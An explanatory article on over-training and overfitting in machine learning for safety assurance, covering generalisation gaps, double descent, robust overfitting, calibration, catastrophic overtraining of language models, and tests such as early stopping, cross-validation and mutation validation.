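# Over-training and Lack of Ensemble Diversity in Machine Learning, and How Safety Assurance Tests for Them

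## When has a model been trained too much?

A machine-learned model has parameters, which are numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts them until the model's outputs on a set of examples are close to the right ones. The examples are only a sample, so some of the patterns they share hold for every input the model will meet, and others are accidental. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), which examines how the safety standard for road vehicles handles machine learning, lists as a safety threat that a model may learn the accidental patterns along with the general ones. We need some notation to determine whether a model has done this and whether it matters.

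### Training error, expected error and the gap between them

Let $f_\theta$ be the model with parameters $\theta$, and let the loss $\ell$ measure how wrong an output is. For a classifier the simplest loss counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The training error is the average loss over the $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$:

$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

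The expected error is the average loss over everything that the same source $D$ could produce:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

The generalisation gap is the difference between them:

$$G(\theta) = R(\theta) - \hat R(\theta)$$

Developers cannot compute $R$ exactly, because they do not have all the inputs, but they can estimate it by counting errors on $m$ examples that played no part in the choice of $\theta$. This estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{R(1-R)/m}$, which is about 0.14 percentage points for an error rate of 2% on 10,000 examples. Developers cannot use the training examples for this, because training chose $\theta$ to make the loss on them small. Salay and colleagues caution safety engineers that even an exact value of $R$ describes an infinite run of inputs, and the error rate over the finite run that a vehicle meets may differ.

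The term "validation" can be misleading. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that in machine learning it means the frequent checks developers make during training to tune the model, whereas in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. Developers therefore use the validation data during training, but not the test data, which Ashmore and colleagues call the verification set.

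Rearranging the definition gives $R = \hat R + G$. Further training lowers the training error $\hat R$ and usually widens the gap $G$. It starts to do harm when $G$ grows faster than $\hat R$ shrinks. The invented figures below show this for a classifier over ten passes through its training data, with validation error as an estimate of $R$.

| Pass | Training error (%) | Validation error (%) | Gap (points) |
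|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 19.3 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 15.2 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 14.7 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 5.2 | 14.9 | 9.7 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 15.5 | 11.7 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 16.3 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 17.2 | 15.2 |

Between passes five and six, training error falls by 2.3 points and the gap grows by 1.8, so error on new inputs falls by half a point. Between passes six and seven, training error falls by 1.8 points but the gap grows by 2.0, so error on new inputs rises from 14.7% to 14.9%. With 2,000 validation examples, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so that rise could easily be chance. By pass ten, the model is nearly perfect on its training data, but its error on new inputs has reached 17.2%, and this 2.5-point rise since pass six is harder to attribute to chance. The gap has grown since the first pass, so choosing the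 model with the smallest gap would mean choosing the one from pass one, which is wrong 31% of the time.

### One word, several complaints

Developers over-train a model when they train or tune it past the point where the property that matters on new inputs starts getting worse. A model is overfitted when it fits details of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. Over-training commonly causes overfitting, but a very flexible model can overfit after little training if it has only forty examples to learn from.

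People who build language models also use "over-training" as a neutral term. They pre-train a model by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. A much-cited 2022 estimate put the most efficient use of training computation at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) uses "over-training" to mean going far beyond that figure, as production systems do with hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter. Developers accept the extra training computation to get a smaller model that needs less computation to run. The model is over-trained relative to a computation budget, but it may still be perfectly good. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 for each of its 8 billion parameters.

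The two senses overlap in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, where Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that long pre-training can damage something the pre-training loss does not measure. Their evidence is easier to understand after the older theory, which could not account for it.

### The classical account

Statisticians explained the upturn in the table by bias and variance. Suppose that the right answer is $y = f^*(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that training on a random sample $S$ yields the model $f_S$. Averaged over samples, the squared error at a new input splits into three parts:

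$$\mathbb{E}\,(y - f_S(x))^2 = \sigma^2 + \big(\mathbb{E}_S f_S(x) - f^*(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_S\, f_S(x)$$

No model can remove the error due to noise. The squared bias is the error that remains after averaging models trained on many samples, and it is large when the model is too inflexible to fit $f^*$. The variance is how much models trained on different samples disagree, and it is large when the model is flexible enough to fit the noise in each sample.

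Training time enters because a model that starts from zero needs time to become flexible. Take a single parameter with true value $w$. The value that best fits the sample is $w + e$, where $e$ is sampling error with mean zero and variance $v$, and $v$ shrinks as the sample grows. Training moves the parameter from 0 towards $w + e$; when it has covered a fraction $s$ of the distance, the expected squared error is

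$$(1-s)^2 w^2 + s^2 v$$

with the bias on the left and the variance on the right. The minimum lies at $s^* = w^2/(w^2+v)$, which is always short of the full distance. With $w = 1$ and $v = 0.25$ the best moment to stop is at 80% of the way, where the error is 0.20; training to the end raises it to 0.25. With a sample twenty-five times as large, $v$ is 0.01, the best moment comes at 99%, and training to the end costs almost nothing (0.0100 instead of 0.0099). Amari and colleagues worked out a statistical theory of over-training for neural networks in the 1990s, and for large samples it points the same way: even a developer who knew the ideal stopping time would gain little by using it.

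On this view, over-training happens when a flexible model is trained on too little data. A network with more parameters than training examples should inevitably over-train, and zero training error should be a sign that it has.

### Results that unsettled it

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on images with randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted those labels. Because random labels are unrelated to the images, a model that fits them all has a training error of 0 but an expected error of 90% when there are ten equally common classes. The same kinds of network, trained on the true labels, also reach a training error of about zero, yet they classify new images well. Both excellent and worthless models can therefore have zero training error and enough parameters to memorise the whole training set.

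Belkin and colleagues then offered, in 2019, a curve that contained the classical picture as its left half. As a model grows, its error on new inputs falls, then rises to a peak near the size at which the model can only just fit every training example (the interpolation threshold), and then falls a second time. They called this double descent. Linear regression already has it. With $n$ examples and $d$ independent, standardised Gaussian inputs, the part of the expected squared error that comes from noise is

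$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}\ \text{ for } d < n-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n-1}\ \text{ for } d > n+1$$

if one takes, wherever many exact fits exist, the one with the smallest coefficients. For 100 examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$ this comes to 1.0 with 50 parameters, 10 with 90 and 98 with 98, then 11 with 110, 1.0 with 200 and 0.11 with 1,000. Near the threshold hardly any freedom remains, and a fit that passes through every noisy example needs wild coefficients. With many more parameters there are countless exact fits, and the smallest of them spreads the noise so thinly that it hardly disturbs a prediction. (The total error also includes whatever part of the signal the smallest fit misses, so it need not fall all the way.)

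The same year, Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in modern deep networks, both as model size increases and as training time increases. This makes a table like the one above hard to interpret, because validation error that rises may later fall again, and ten passes are not enough to rule that out.

Theorists later worked out when a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict nearly as well as possible, which Bartlett and colleagues named benign overfitting in 2020. Roughly, the data must have a few important directions that carry the signal and a great many unimportant ones in which the model can store the noise. Whether overfitting is benign therefore depends on both the model and its data, and "benign" refers only to average prediction error.

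So a wide gap between training error and expected error is not a defect by itself. A classifier with 0% training error and 3% expected error has a gap six times as wide as one with 4.5% and 5%, but it is the better classifier. A wide gap does show that training error is useless as evidence about new inputs, though a careful assessor would not have accepted it as evidence anyway.

Training for as long as possible fails for adversarial robustness, as the experiments in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) show. The paper describes such training as common practice, and the evidence discussed so far would otherwise support it.

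### Robustness to adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly in order to change a classifier's answer. The usual defence, adversarial training, builds the attack into the objective. For each training image it looks for the most damaging alteration $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$, and then adjusts the parameters to classify the altered image correctly:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), y_i)$$

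The inner search takes small steps that increase the loss and brings the result back within the size limit whenever it exceeds that limit. The robust error is the error rate under such an attack.

Rice and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment of this kind on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. They cut the learning rate, the size of each training step, after 100 passes and again after 150. Shortly after the first cut, the robust error on test data fell to a low of 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training data kept falling. They found the same pattern, which they call robust overfitting, on every data set they tried, both when they limited the largest change to any one pixel value ($\ell_\infty$) and when they limited the overall length of the change ($\ell_2$).

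| Data set | Measure | Lowest robust error (%) | Robust error at the end (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | $\ell_\infty$ | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | $\ell_2$ | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
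| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

The "lowest" column is optimistic, because its values were picked using the test data. Rice and colleagues tested how close early stopping could get without that data. They set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images as validation data, trained a smaller network, and kept the version with the best validation result. Its error on the test data was 46.9%, 0.2 points above the 46.7% of the best version chosen using the test data.

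It also rewrote some recent history. TRADES, a newer training method that researchers had taken for a substantial advance, had a published robust error of 43.4%. When Rice and colleagues stopped the older method at its best point, with the same network design and the same attack, they got 42.3%; when they let TRADES run to the end, it deteriorated to 50.6%. Much of the apparent progress in methods had been a difference in when people stopped. (These are error rates against one particular attack, and a slightly stronger implementation of it moved the 42.3% to 43.2%.)

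Double descent does not undo the harm from training too long. Rice and colleagues trained networks of many widths and found the second descent, with very wide networks more robust both at their best point in training and at the end. At every width, though, the network was clearly less robust at the end than at its best point. The classical account counts both more parameters and more passes over the data as added "complexity", but here they had opposite effects on robustness.

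### Calibrated confidence

A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, may lean less on a classifier being right than on its signalling when it is likely to be wrong. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a car that should rely on its other sensors for braking whenever its camera network is unsure of an obstruction. That arrangement needs calibrated confidence: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the discrepancy,

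$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in bin $m$ and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. For high-risk uses Guo and colleagues mention a stricter relative, which takes the worst bin instead of the average.

One experiment tracked a 110-layer network's error rate and log-loss on test data as it trained on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. Both measures dropped at pass 250, when the learning rate fell. After that, the log-loss rose for the rest of training, while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

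A model can get more answers right and still have a worse loss. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can only reduce the training loss further by becoming more confident. This is safe on the training data, where it makes few mistakes, but on new data it also becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Suppose, with made-up probabilities, that a network gets 71 of 100 new images right and gives the true class a probability of 0.8 on those and 0.1 on the other 29. Its average log-loss is 0.83. After more training, it gets 73 right and gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on those, but only 0.005 on the 27 it misses. Its average log-loss rises to 1.44, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

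After pass 250, that network is over-trained for the car with the fallback sensors, but not for a photo-sorting service. The margin matters for the car, since a network of this depth had an average calibration error of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.9% for a small design from the 1990s. Similarly, when Guo and colleagues increased weight decay, a regularisation penalty on large parameters, calibration kept improving well after accuracy had peaked. They do not claim to have shown causation.

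The damage is also easy to repair, unlike robust overfitting. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by one number $T$, chosen on validation data, before turning them into probabilities. This keeps the ranking of the classes the same, so accuracy doesn't change. In the case just mentioned, it reduced the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) found, in a theoretical analysis, that calibration error has its own peak near the interpolation threshold and that temperature scaling removes it. The paper recommends tuning for the fewest errors first and rescaling the confidence afterwards.

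For temperature scaling, Guo and colleagues assume that the validation data come from the same source as the inputs in service. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which studied newer models, cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated when the inputs shifted. A temperature chosen using data from summer roads may therefore not keep a model well calibrated on winter roads.

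### Later fine-tuning

After pre-training a language model, developers usually fine-tune it before deployment, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to make it follow instructions and avoid harmful outputs. The quality that matters is therefore that of the fine-tuned model, which does not exist yet during pre-training.

Springer and colleagues took published snapshots from throughout the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model, and fine-tuned many of them to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, later snapshots did better on every task. After fine-tuning, the model pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on question answering. Overall, it performed as well as a model pre-trained on half as many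 tokens. They did not find this effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and they leave open whether it would appear with more training.

Their explanation is that long pre-training makes a model brittle. They pre-trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of fixed size to the parameters. The noise did more harm the longer a model had been pre-trained. Longer pre-training also improved the model before noise was added, so the loss with noise followed a U-shaped curve, falling while the improvement outweighed the growing sensitivity and then rising. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same U shape. A lower learning rate changes the model less and can delay the rise in loss, though it may also leave the model worse at the new task.

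In a simplified linear model they can say where the turn lies. Pre-training there picks up features one at a time in order of strength, $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots$, and the disturbance adds noise of variance $\gamma^2$ to two layers of $d \times d$ weights. Learning the $n$th feature then changes the loss of the disturbed model by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Once the features still to be learned are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, this is positive, and each further one leaves the disturbed model worse off.

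Springer and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the OLMo evidence. All the snapshots came from one run in which the learning rate fell steadily, so later snapshots had both seen more text and taken smaller steps. Several 2026 papers address this problem. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the harm more to the falling rate than to the amount of text. Their argument rests on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. In plain gradient descent, sharpness tends to grow until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so a smaller rate permits a sharper model. Two models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, had kept a constant rate for most of pre-training and lowered it only near the end. In both, sharpness stayed level until the rate fell, then shot up. In SmolLM3, the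 amount that the model forgot during fine-tuning jumped at the same moment. Rofin and colleagues call this correlational.

Yano and colleagues pre-trained some models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a learning rate that never fell, and others with the usual schedules. The constant-rate models had higher loss on held-out text, by 0.071 at the smaller size and 0.127 at the larger. After fine-tuning, however, they outperformed the best of the others by an average of 0.3 points at the smaller size and 1.1 at the larger. The 0.3-point margin is small, but the constant-rate models also did better when the researchers added an intermediate training stage, by 0.8 and 1.1 points.

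Does this acquit the token count? Probably not entirely. In the small controlled runs of Springer and colleagues every model ended with its learning rate at zero, and those with more tokens still suffered more. Against that, a schedule stretched over more tokens also spends more steps at low rates, so even these runs do not separate the two causes cleanly. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, supply the common thread with an approximation. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by $\Delta$, the pre-training loss rises by about

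$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa(\Delta)$$

where $\kappa(\Delta)$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Anything that lowers the curvature should help, whatever raised it.

They tested this with a training rule that seeks flat regions of the loss. They pre-trained a 60-million-parameter model with the rule on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on program code. Its pre-training loss rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an otherwise identical, conventionally trained model that did equally well on the new task. The advantage remained when they compared models with equal pre-training loss, so slower learning does not explain it. They also applied the rule to a 1-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, using it for only the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training. This reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics, and by 40% when they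 compressed the parameters to four bits each.

The most extensive of these studies, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026), compares two optimisers, the rules that turn errors into parameter changes. It covers nearly 600 pre-training runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models of 30 to 600 million parameters. When each optimiser was tuned for the lowest pre-training loss, the newer one, Muon, always reached a lower loss than the older one, AdamW. But past a certain amount of pre-training data, the AdamW models learned more and forgot less during fine-tuning. On one mathematics data set, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest, which is half the ratio that makes the most efficient use of compute according to the 2022 estimate.

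This evidence has limits. Three of the five works come from overlapping teams at Carnegie Mellon University, though Rofin and colleagues in Lausanne and Yano and colleagues in Japan independently reached compatible results. No model in the five works has more than 8 billion parameters. The outcomes are losses and benchmark scores, so a developer whose safety case relies on a model still refusing dangerous requests after a customer fine-tunes it would have to measure that separately.

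### Against which property?

Over-training can arguably be judged only against the property on which the safety case relies. This follows from the definition, which already mentions "the property that matters", but it makes a practical difference only because the interesting properties do not all peak at the same point in training. That is an empirical finding, and the clearest example is a run in which Guo and colleagues found that log-loss and accuracy were best at different points, for the same network and the same test images.

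Developers could replace the crude number they have been watching with a more sensitive general measure, but the obvious candidate, log-loss on held-out data, would still miss some kinds of harm. It does catch the loss of calibration. However, Yano and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found that the model with the better held-out loss was the worse model after fine-tuning. Log-loss catches a loss of robustness only if someone computes it on attacked inputs, which means they must already have decided to test for robustness.

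Whether a model has been trained too much should be judged on the system as it will run, after every later step. Temperature scaling can undo a loss of calibration, and a lower learning rate during fine-tuning can avoid some of the forgetting, so a snapshot that looks over-trained may still yield a sound product. A developer who needs both accuracy and calibration can therefore train for accuracy and then rescale, rather than compromise between two stopping times. The experiments of Rice and colleagues show no comparable way to restore robustness after training, so a developer who needs robustness has to have kept the earlier snapshot.

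The definition of "property" must also include the inputs on which the property has to hold. Salay and colleagues observe that safety-critical cases are often rare and may be under-represented in training data. Suppose that 1% of a pedestrian detector's inputs are night scenes in rain. Further training lowers the error on the other 99% from 3.0% to 2.5% but raises it on the night scenes from 5% to 10%. The overall error falls from 3.02% to 2.58%, so a validation curve that averages over all inputs gives no reason to stop training. If the hazard analysis, the developers' study of how the system could cause harm, names pedestrians at night, the model is over-trained, and only a separate count of errors on night scenes will reveal it. A validation set of 2,000 images would contain about twenty such scenes, so the rise from 5% to 10% would amount to one extra error.

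## How is over-training prevented and detected?

Developers can limit over-training while a model trains, and they or an assessor can check for it afterwards. The most common way to prevent it is early stopping, which only requires developers to measure the error on validation data regularly and stop training when that error stops falling.

### Early stopping

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the error to watch and a number of passes, the patience.
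2. After each pass through the training data, compute that error on the validation data.
3. If it is the lowest so far, save a copy of the parameters and set a counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
4. When the counter reaches the patience, stop training and return the saved copy.

The hypothetical classifier had its lowest validation error at pass six, so with a patience of three, training stops after pass nine and returns the model from pass six.

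A longer patience takes more computation but may produce a better model. *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check* (Li, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a patience of 20 stops training at pass 70 and returns the model from pass 50. With a patience of 40, the same run continues to pass 140 and returns the model from pass 100, which has a lower loss. Because of double descent, no patience is certain to be long enough.

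The saved model's validation error is slightly too low because the procedure picked the lowest of many noisy measurements. If ten snapshots are equally good and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.8 points, the lowest measurement will be about 1.2 points too low on average. In practice, the snapshots are measured on the same validation examples, so their errors rise and fall together and the bias is smaller. Developers still need separate test data for the finished model. If the model must resist attacks, they also have to monitor the robust error.

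### Regularisation and more data

Weight decay adds a penalty on large parameters to the training loss, so that training minimises

$$\hat R(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2$$

Weight decay with penalty strength $\lambda$ multiplies every parameter by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step of plain gradient descent, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, before the usual adjustment. Its effect resembles that of early stopping. If a single parameter has squared loss $\tfrac12(\theta - (w+e))^2$, where $w$ is the true value and $e$ the sampling error, training to the end with weight decay takes it to $(w+e)/(1+\lambda)$. With $w=1$ and a sampling variance of 0.25, the best penalty is $\lambda = 0.25$, which leaves the parameter at 80% of the value that best fits the sample. Early stopping did best at the same point. Developers usually find $\lambda$ by trying several values, each of which requires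 a training run. If $\lambda$ is too large, the model cannot fit even the general patterns.

Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step and normally uses all of them after training, so no unit can rely on particular others being present. This makes memorising harder but does not always prevent it. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained small networks on handwritten digits with either true or random labels, using dropout fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With random labels, a higher fraction made training slower and its result worse. The networks that memorised random labels still worked when the researchers removed as many units as dropout had removed in training, but deteriorated quickly beyond that. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network with enough capacity can store the same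 information in several units, making just enough copies to withstand dropout.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as shifted, rotated or mirrored images, and keeps their original labels. This enlarges the training set without new recordings, but it relies on developers to judge whether the labels still apply. Mirroring works for a photograph of a cat, but it turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign, which makes the original label wrong.

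*Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise* (Pavlitskaya, Oswald and Zöllner, 2022) reports results for 16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without a combination of such methods. Half were VGG networks, which are plain stacks of layers, and half were ResNets, which have shortcuts between layers. The smaller networks had the following validation accuracies.

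| Design | Training images | With the package (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 45,000 | 91.7 | 70.6 |
| VGG | 5,000 | 69.1 | 54.3 |
| ResNet | 45,000 | 91.0 | 82.8 |
| ResNet | 5,000 | 51.3 | 53.6 |

Pavlitskaya and colleagues conclude that training set size mattered most. The package of changes helped in three cases and was slightly harmful in the fourth. These differences cannot be attributed to weight decay or dropout specifically, because the package also changed the learning rate, batch size and input scaling, and the ResNets did not use dropout.

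### The gap and its margin of error

The simplest test compares training error with test error. Suppose that a model is wrong on 0.5% of its training data and on 200 of 10,000 test inputs, or 2.0%. The standard error of the test result is 0.14 points, which gives a 95% margin of 1.96 times that, or 0.27 points, so the expected error is probably between 1.73% and 2.27%. The training error needs no margin because the generalisation gap is defined using the error on exactly those examples. The gap is therefore probably between 1.23 and 1.77 points. It is certainly not zero, but a good model can have a gap of this size. The model would comfortably meet a requirement of at most 2.5% errors, but this test would not show that it meets a requirement of at most 2.0%.

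A difference between validation and test error is more suspicious. If the same model had made errors on only 1.4% of 10,000 validation examples, its validation error would be 0.6 percentage points below its test error. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.36 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Both sets are supposed to come from the same source, and neither was used directly to fit the parameters, so the developers have probably tuned their settings to the validation data.

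The margin covers only the chance variation from drawing these 10,000 inputs instead of others from the same source. It does not cover wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, estimate that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets. On a set with that many wrong labels, a model with a measured error of 2.0% must be reproducing some of the wrong labels. A test of this size also cannot rule out very rare failures. Even with no errors in 10,000 inputs, an assessor can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.03%. Supporting a claim of one error in a million would take about three million inputs without an error.

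### Cross-validation

Developers with only a few hundred examples, too few to set aside a large test set, can use k-fold cross-validation. They split the data into $k$ equal parts and train $k$ models, each on all the parts except one. They then measure each model's error on the part it did not train on and average the results. An average far above the training error may indicate over-training. A wide spread in error between the parts is also a warning sign, because it suggests that the result depends heavily on which examples were in the training data.

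Cross-validation tests the training procedure rather than the finished model, which developers usually train afterwards on all the data. It is also slow. Li and colleagues cite a model for finding related questions on a programming forum that took about 14 hours to train, so five-fold cross-validation would take about 70 hours.

If developers also use cross-validation to choose their settings, the best average score overstates the model's performance, for the same reason as in early stopping. Yu, Hamdan and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Empirical Comparison between Cross-Validation and Mutation-Validation in Model Selection* by nesting one cross-validation inside another. They used the inner one to choose the settings and the outer one to measure the chosen model on data that had not been used to choose it.

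*Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, notes that cross-validation is unlikely to reveal overfitting if the data do not represent the inputs the model will receive in use. For example, a model that has learned the quirks of one hospital's scanner can do well on every held-out part of that hospital's data. The survey adds that it is often unclear how much overfitting is acceptable, and cross-validation cannot settle that question.

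### Errors on safety-relevant subsets

Assessors count errors separately for each situation named in the hazard analysis, to catch harm that the overall average hides. This requires many examples. With 5 errors on 100 rainy night scenes, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%, too wide to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point either way takes about 1,800 such scenes. If they make up 1% of ordinary recordings, the assessor would have to go through about 180,000 images to find them.

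Collecting such scenes on purpose is usually cheaper. Ashmore and colleagues allow the data for verifying a model to include examples chosen to demonstrate a particular point, even where it would be wrong to put them in the training data. The average error over such an enriched set does not estimate the expected error in service, so assessors have to report each subset separately or reweight the results.

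Comparing two snapshots from the same training run needs fewer scenes, because only the scenes where they disagree matter. Suppose that, out of 1,000 night scenes, the later snapshot gets 60 wrong that the earlier one got right, and 20 right that the earlier one got wrong. If the two were equally good, the 80 disagreements would split about 40 to 40, with a standard deviation of 4.5. A split of 60 to 20 is 4.5 standard deviations from that, so the extra training almost certainly made the model worse on night scenes. This comparison is called McNemar's test.

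Testing many subsets makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent subsets and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 64%. Assessors can lower the chance on each subset to 0.25%, which keeps the overall chance below 5% but makes real harm harder to detect. Subset tests also can't reveal a problem in a situation that nobody thought to list.

### Disturbing the inputs

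Small changes to the training examples may reduce a model's accuracy more if it has memorised the examples than if it has learned the general pattern. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested this by shifting and rotating the training images by increasing amounts, choosing the alterations that most reduced each network's performance. They recorded the largest drop in accuracy from one amount to the next.

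Among their 16 networks, the largest loss of accuracy in a single step was at most 39 points for those with a gap of up to 17 points between training and validation accuracy, and at least 49 points for those with a gap of 22 points or more. A threshold of 45 points would sort all 16 correctly. But it would wrongly reject LeNet, a small older design they tested afterwards, which lost 58 points in one step on handwritten digits despite a gap of only 0.6 points. The measures against overfitting also included training on shifted images, so the test may partly have measured whether a network had been trained on such changes.

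Other disturbances worked less well. Random noise, simulated blur and simulated bad weather did not reliably separate the networks. A quick adversarial attack, which changes each pixel in the direction that increases the loss, separated the ResNets but not the VGG networks.

A more recent method, the *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025), adds noise to the validation inputs instead and is meant for small clinical data sets in which one outcome is rare. Developers train the candidate models as usual, add noise to the patients' measurements, and compare how well the models still perform. They don't need to retrain the models on corrupted data.

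The framework does not alter the validation labels, because wrong labels would lower the scores of the better models most. If two models for a yes-or-no diagnosis are right 95% and 75% of the time, flipping 10% of the labels at random lowers their expected scores to 86% and 70%, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 16. The problem is worse when the outcome is rare. If 10 of 200 patients are ill, flipping 5% of the labels at random would label an average of 9.5 healthy patients as ill, and a perfect model would appear to miss about half of the patients labelled ill.

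All these tests measure how sensitive a model is to changes in its inputs, and even a model that generalises well can be sensitive to them. If the altered inputs resemble those the model will receive in service, a failure on them matters regardless of its cause.

### Retraining with wrong labels

*Model Validation Using Mutated Training Labels* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test that needs no held-out data, first called perturbed model validation and later mutation validation. The developer changes a fraction $r$ of the training labels to wrong ones, retrains the model from scratch, and measures its accuracy on the changed training data. A model that can memorise anything stays at 100% however many labels are wrong. A model that learns only the true pattern still predicts the original labels, so its accuracy falls to $1-r$. A plot of accuracy against $r$ therefore has a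 slope of about 0 for the first model and about $-1$ for the second. A model too simple to learn anything also has a slope near 0, so a slope near 0 signals either overfitting or underfitting.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues retrained all their networks with up to half the labels changed. The results for the eight VGG networks, ordered by gap, show what the test misses.

| Size | Training images | Package used | Gap (points) | Slope |
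|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 45,000 | yes | 7.0 | 0.94 |
| Large | 45,000 | yes | 10.1 | 1.05 |
| Large | 45,000 | no | 22.8 | 1.42 |
| Small | 45,000 | no | 29.4 | 0.002 |
| Small | 5,000 | yes | 30.7 | 1.08 |
| Large | 5,000 | yes | 42.3 | 0.99 |
| Small | 5,000 | no | 45.6 | 0.04 |
| Large | 5,000 | no | 54.2 | 0.002 |

Three networks with gaps of 23 to 42 points have slopes of about 1 or more and would pass, although one of them classified only 58% of the validation images correctly. The four networks trained with the package all pass, whether or not they had enough data. The test appears to measure whether a training procedure can memorise wrong labels, not whether the model it produced from the right labels works on new inputs. It also ranked a ResNet with 51% validation accuracy (slope 0.45) above one with 82% (slope 0.13). This agrees with the random-label experiments of 2017,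 in which networks that could memorise random labels still generalised well from true labels.

Yu and colleagues examined a version that needs only two training runs. It changes a fraction $\eta$ of the labels, usually 0.2, and computes

$$m = (1-2\eta)\,T_S(f_\eta) + T_S(f) - T_{S_\eta}(f_\eta) + \eta$$

Here $f$ is the model trained on the original data $S$, $f_\eta$ is the model trained on the changed data $S_\eta$, and $T$ is accuracy on the data in its subscript. For a yes-or-no task, an ideal pattern-learner scores $0.6 + 1 - 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0$. A pure memoriser also fits the wrong labels, so its predictions match only 80% of the original labels and it scores $0.48 + 1 - 1 + 0.2 = 0.68$. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 if the two classes are equally common. The developer chooses the model with the highest score.

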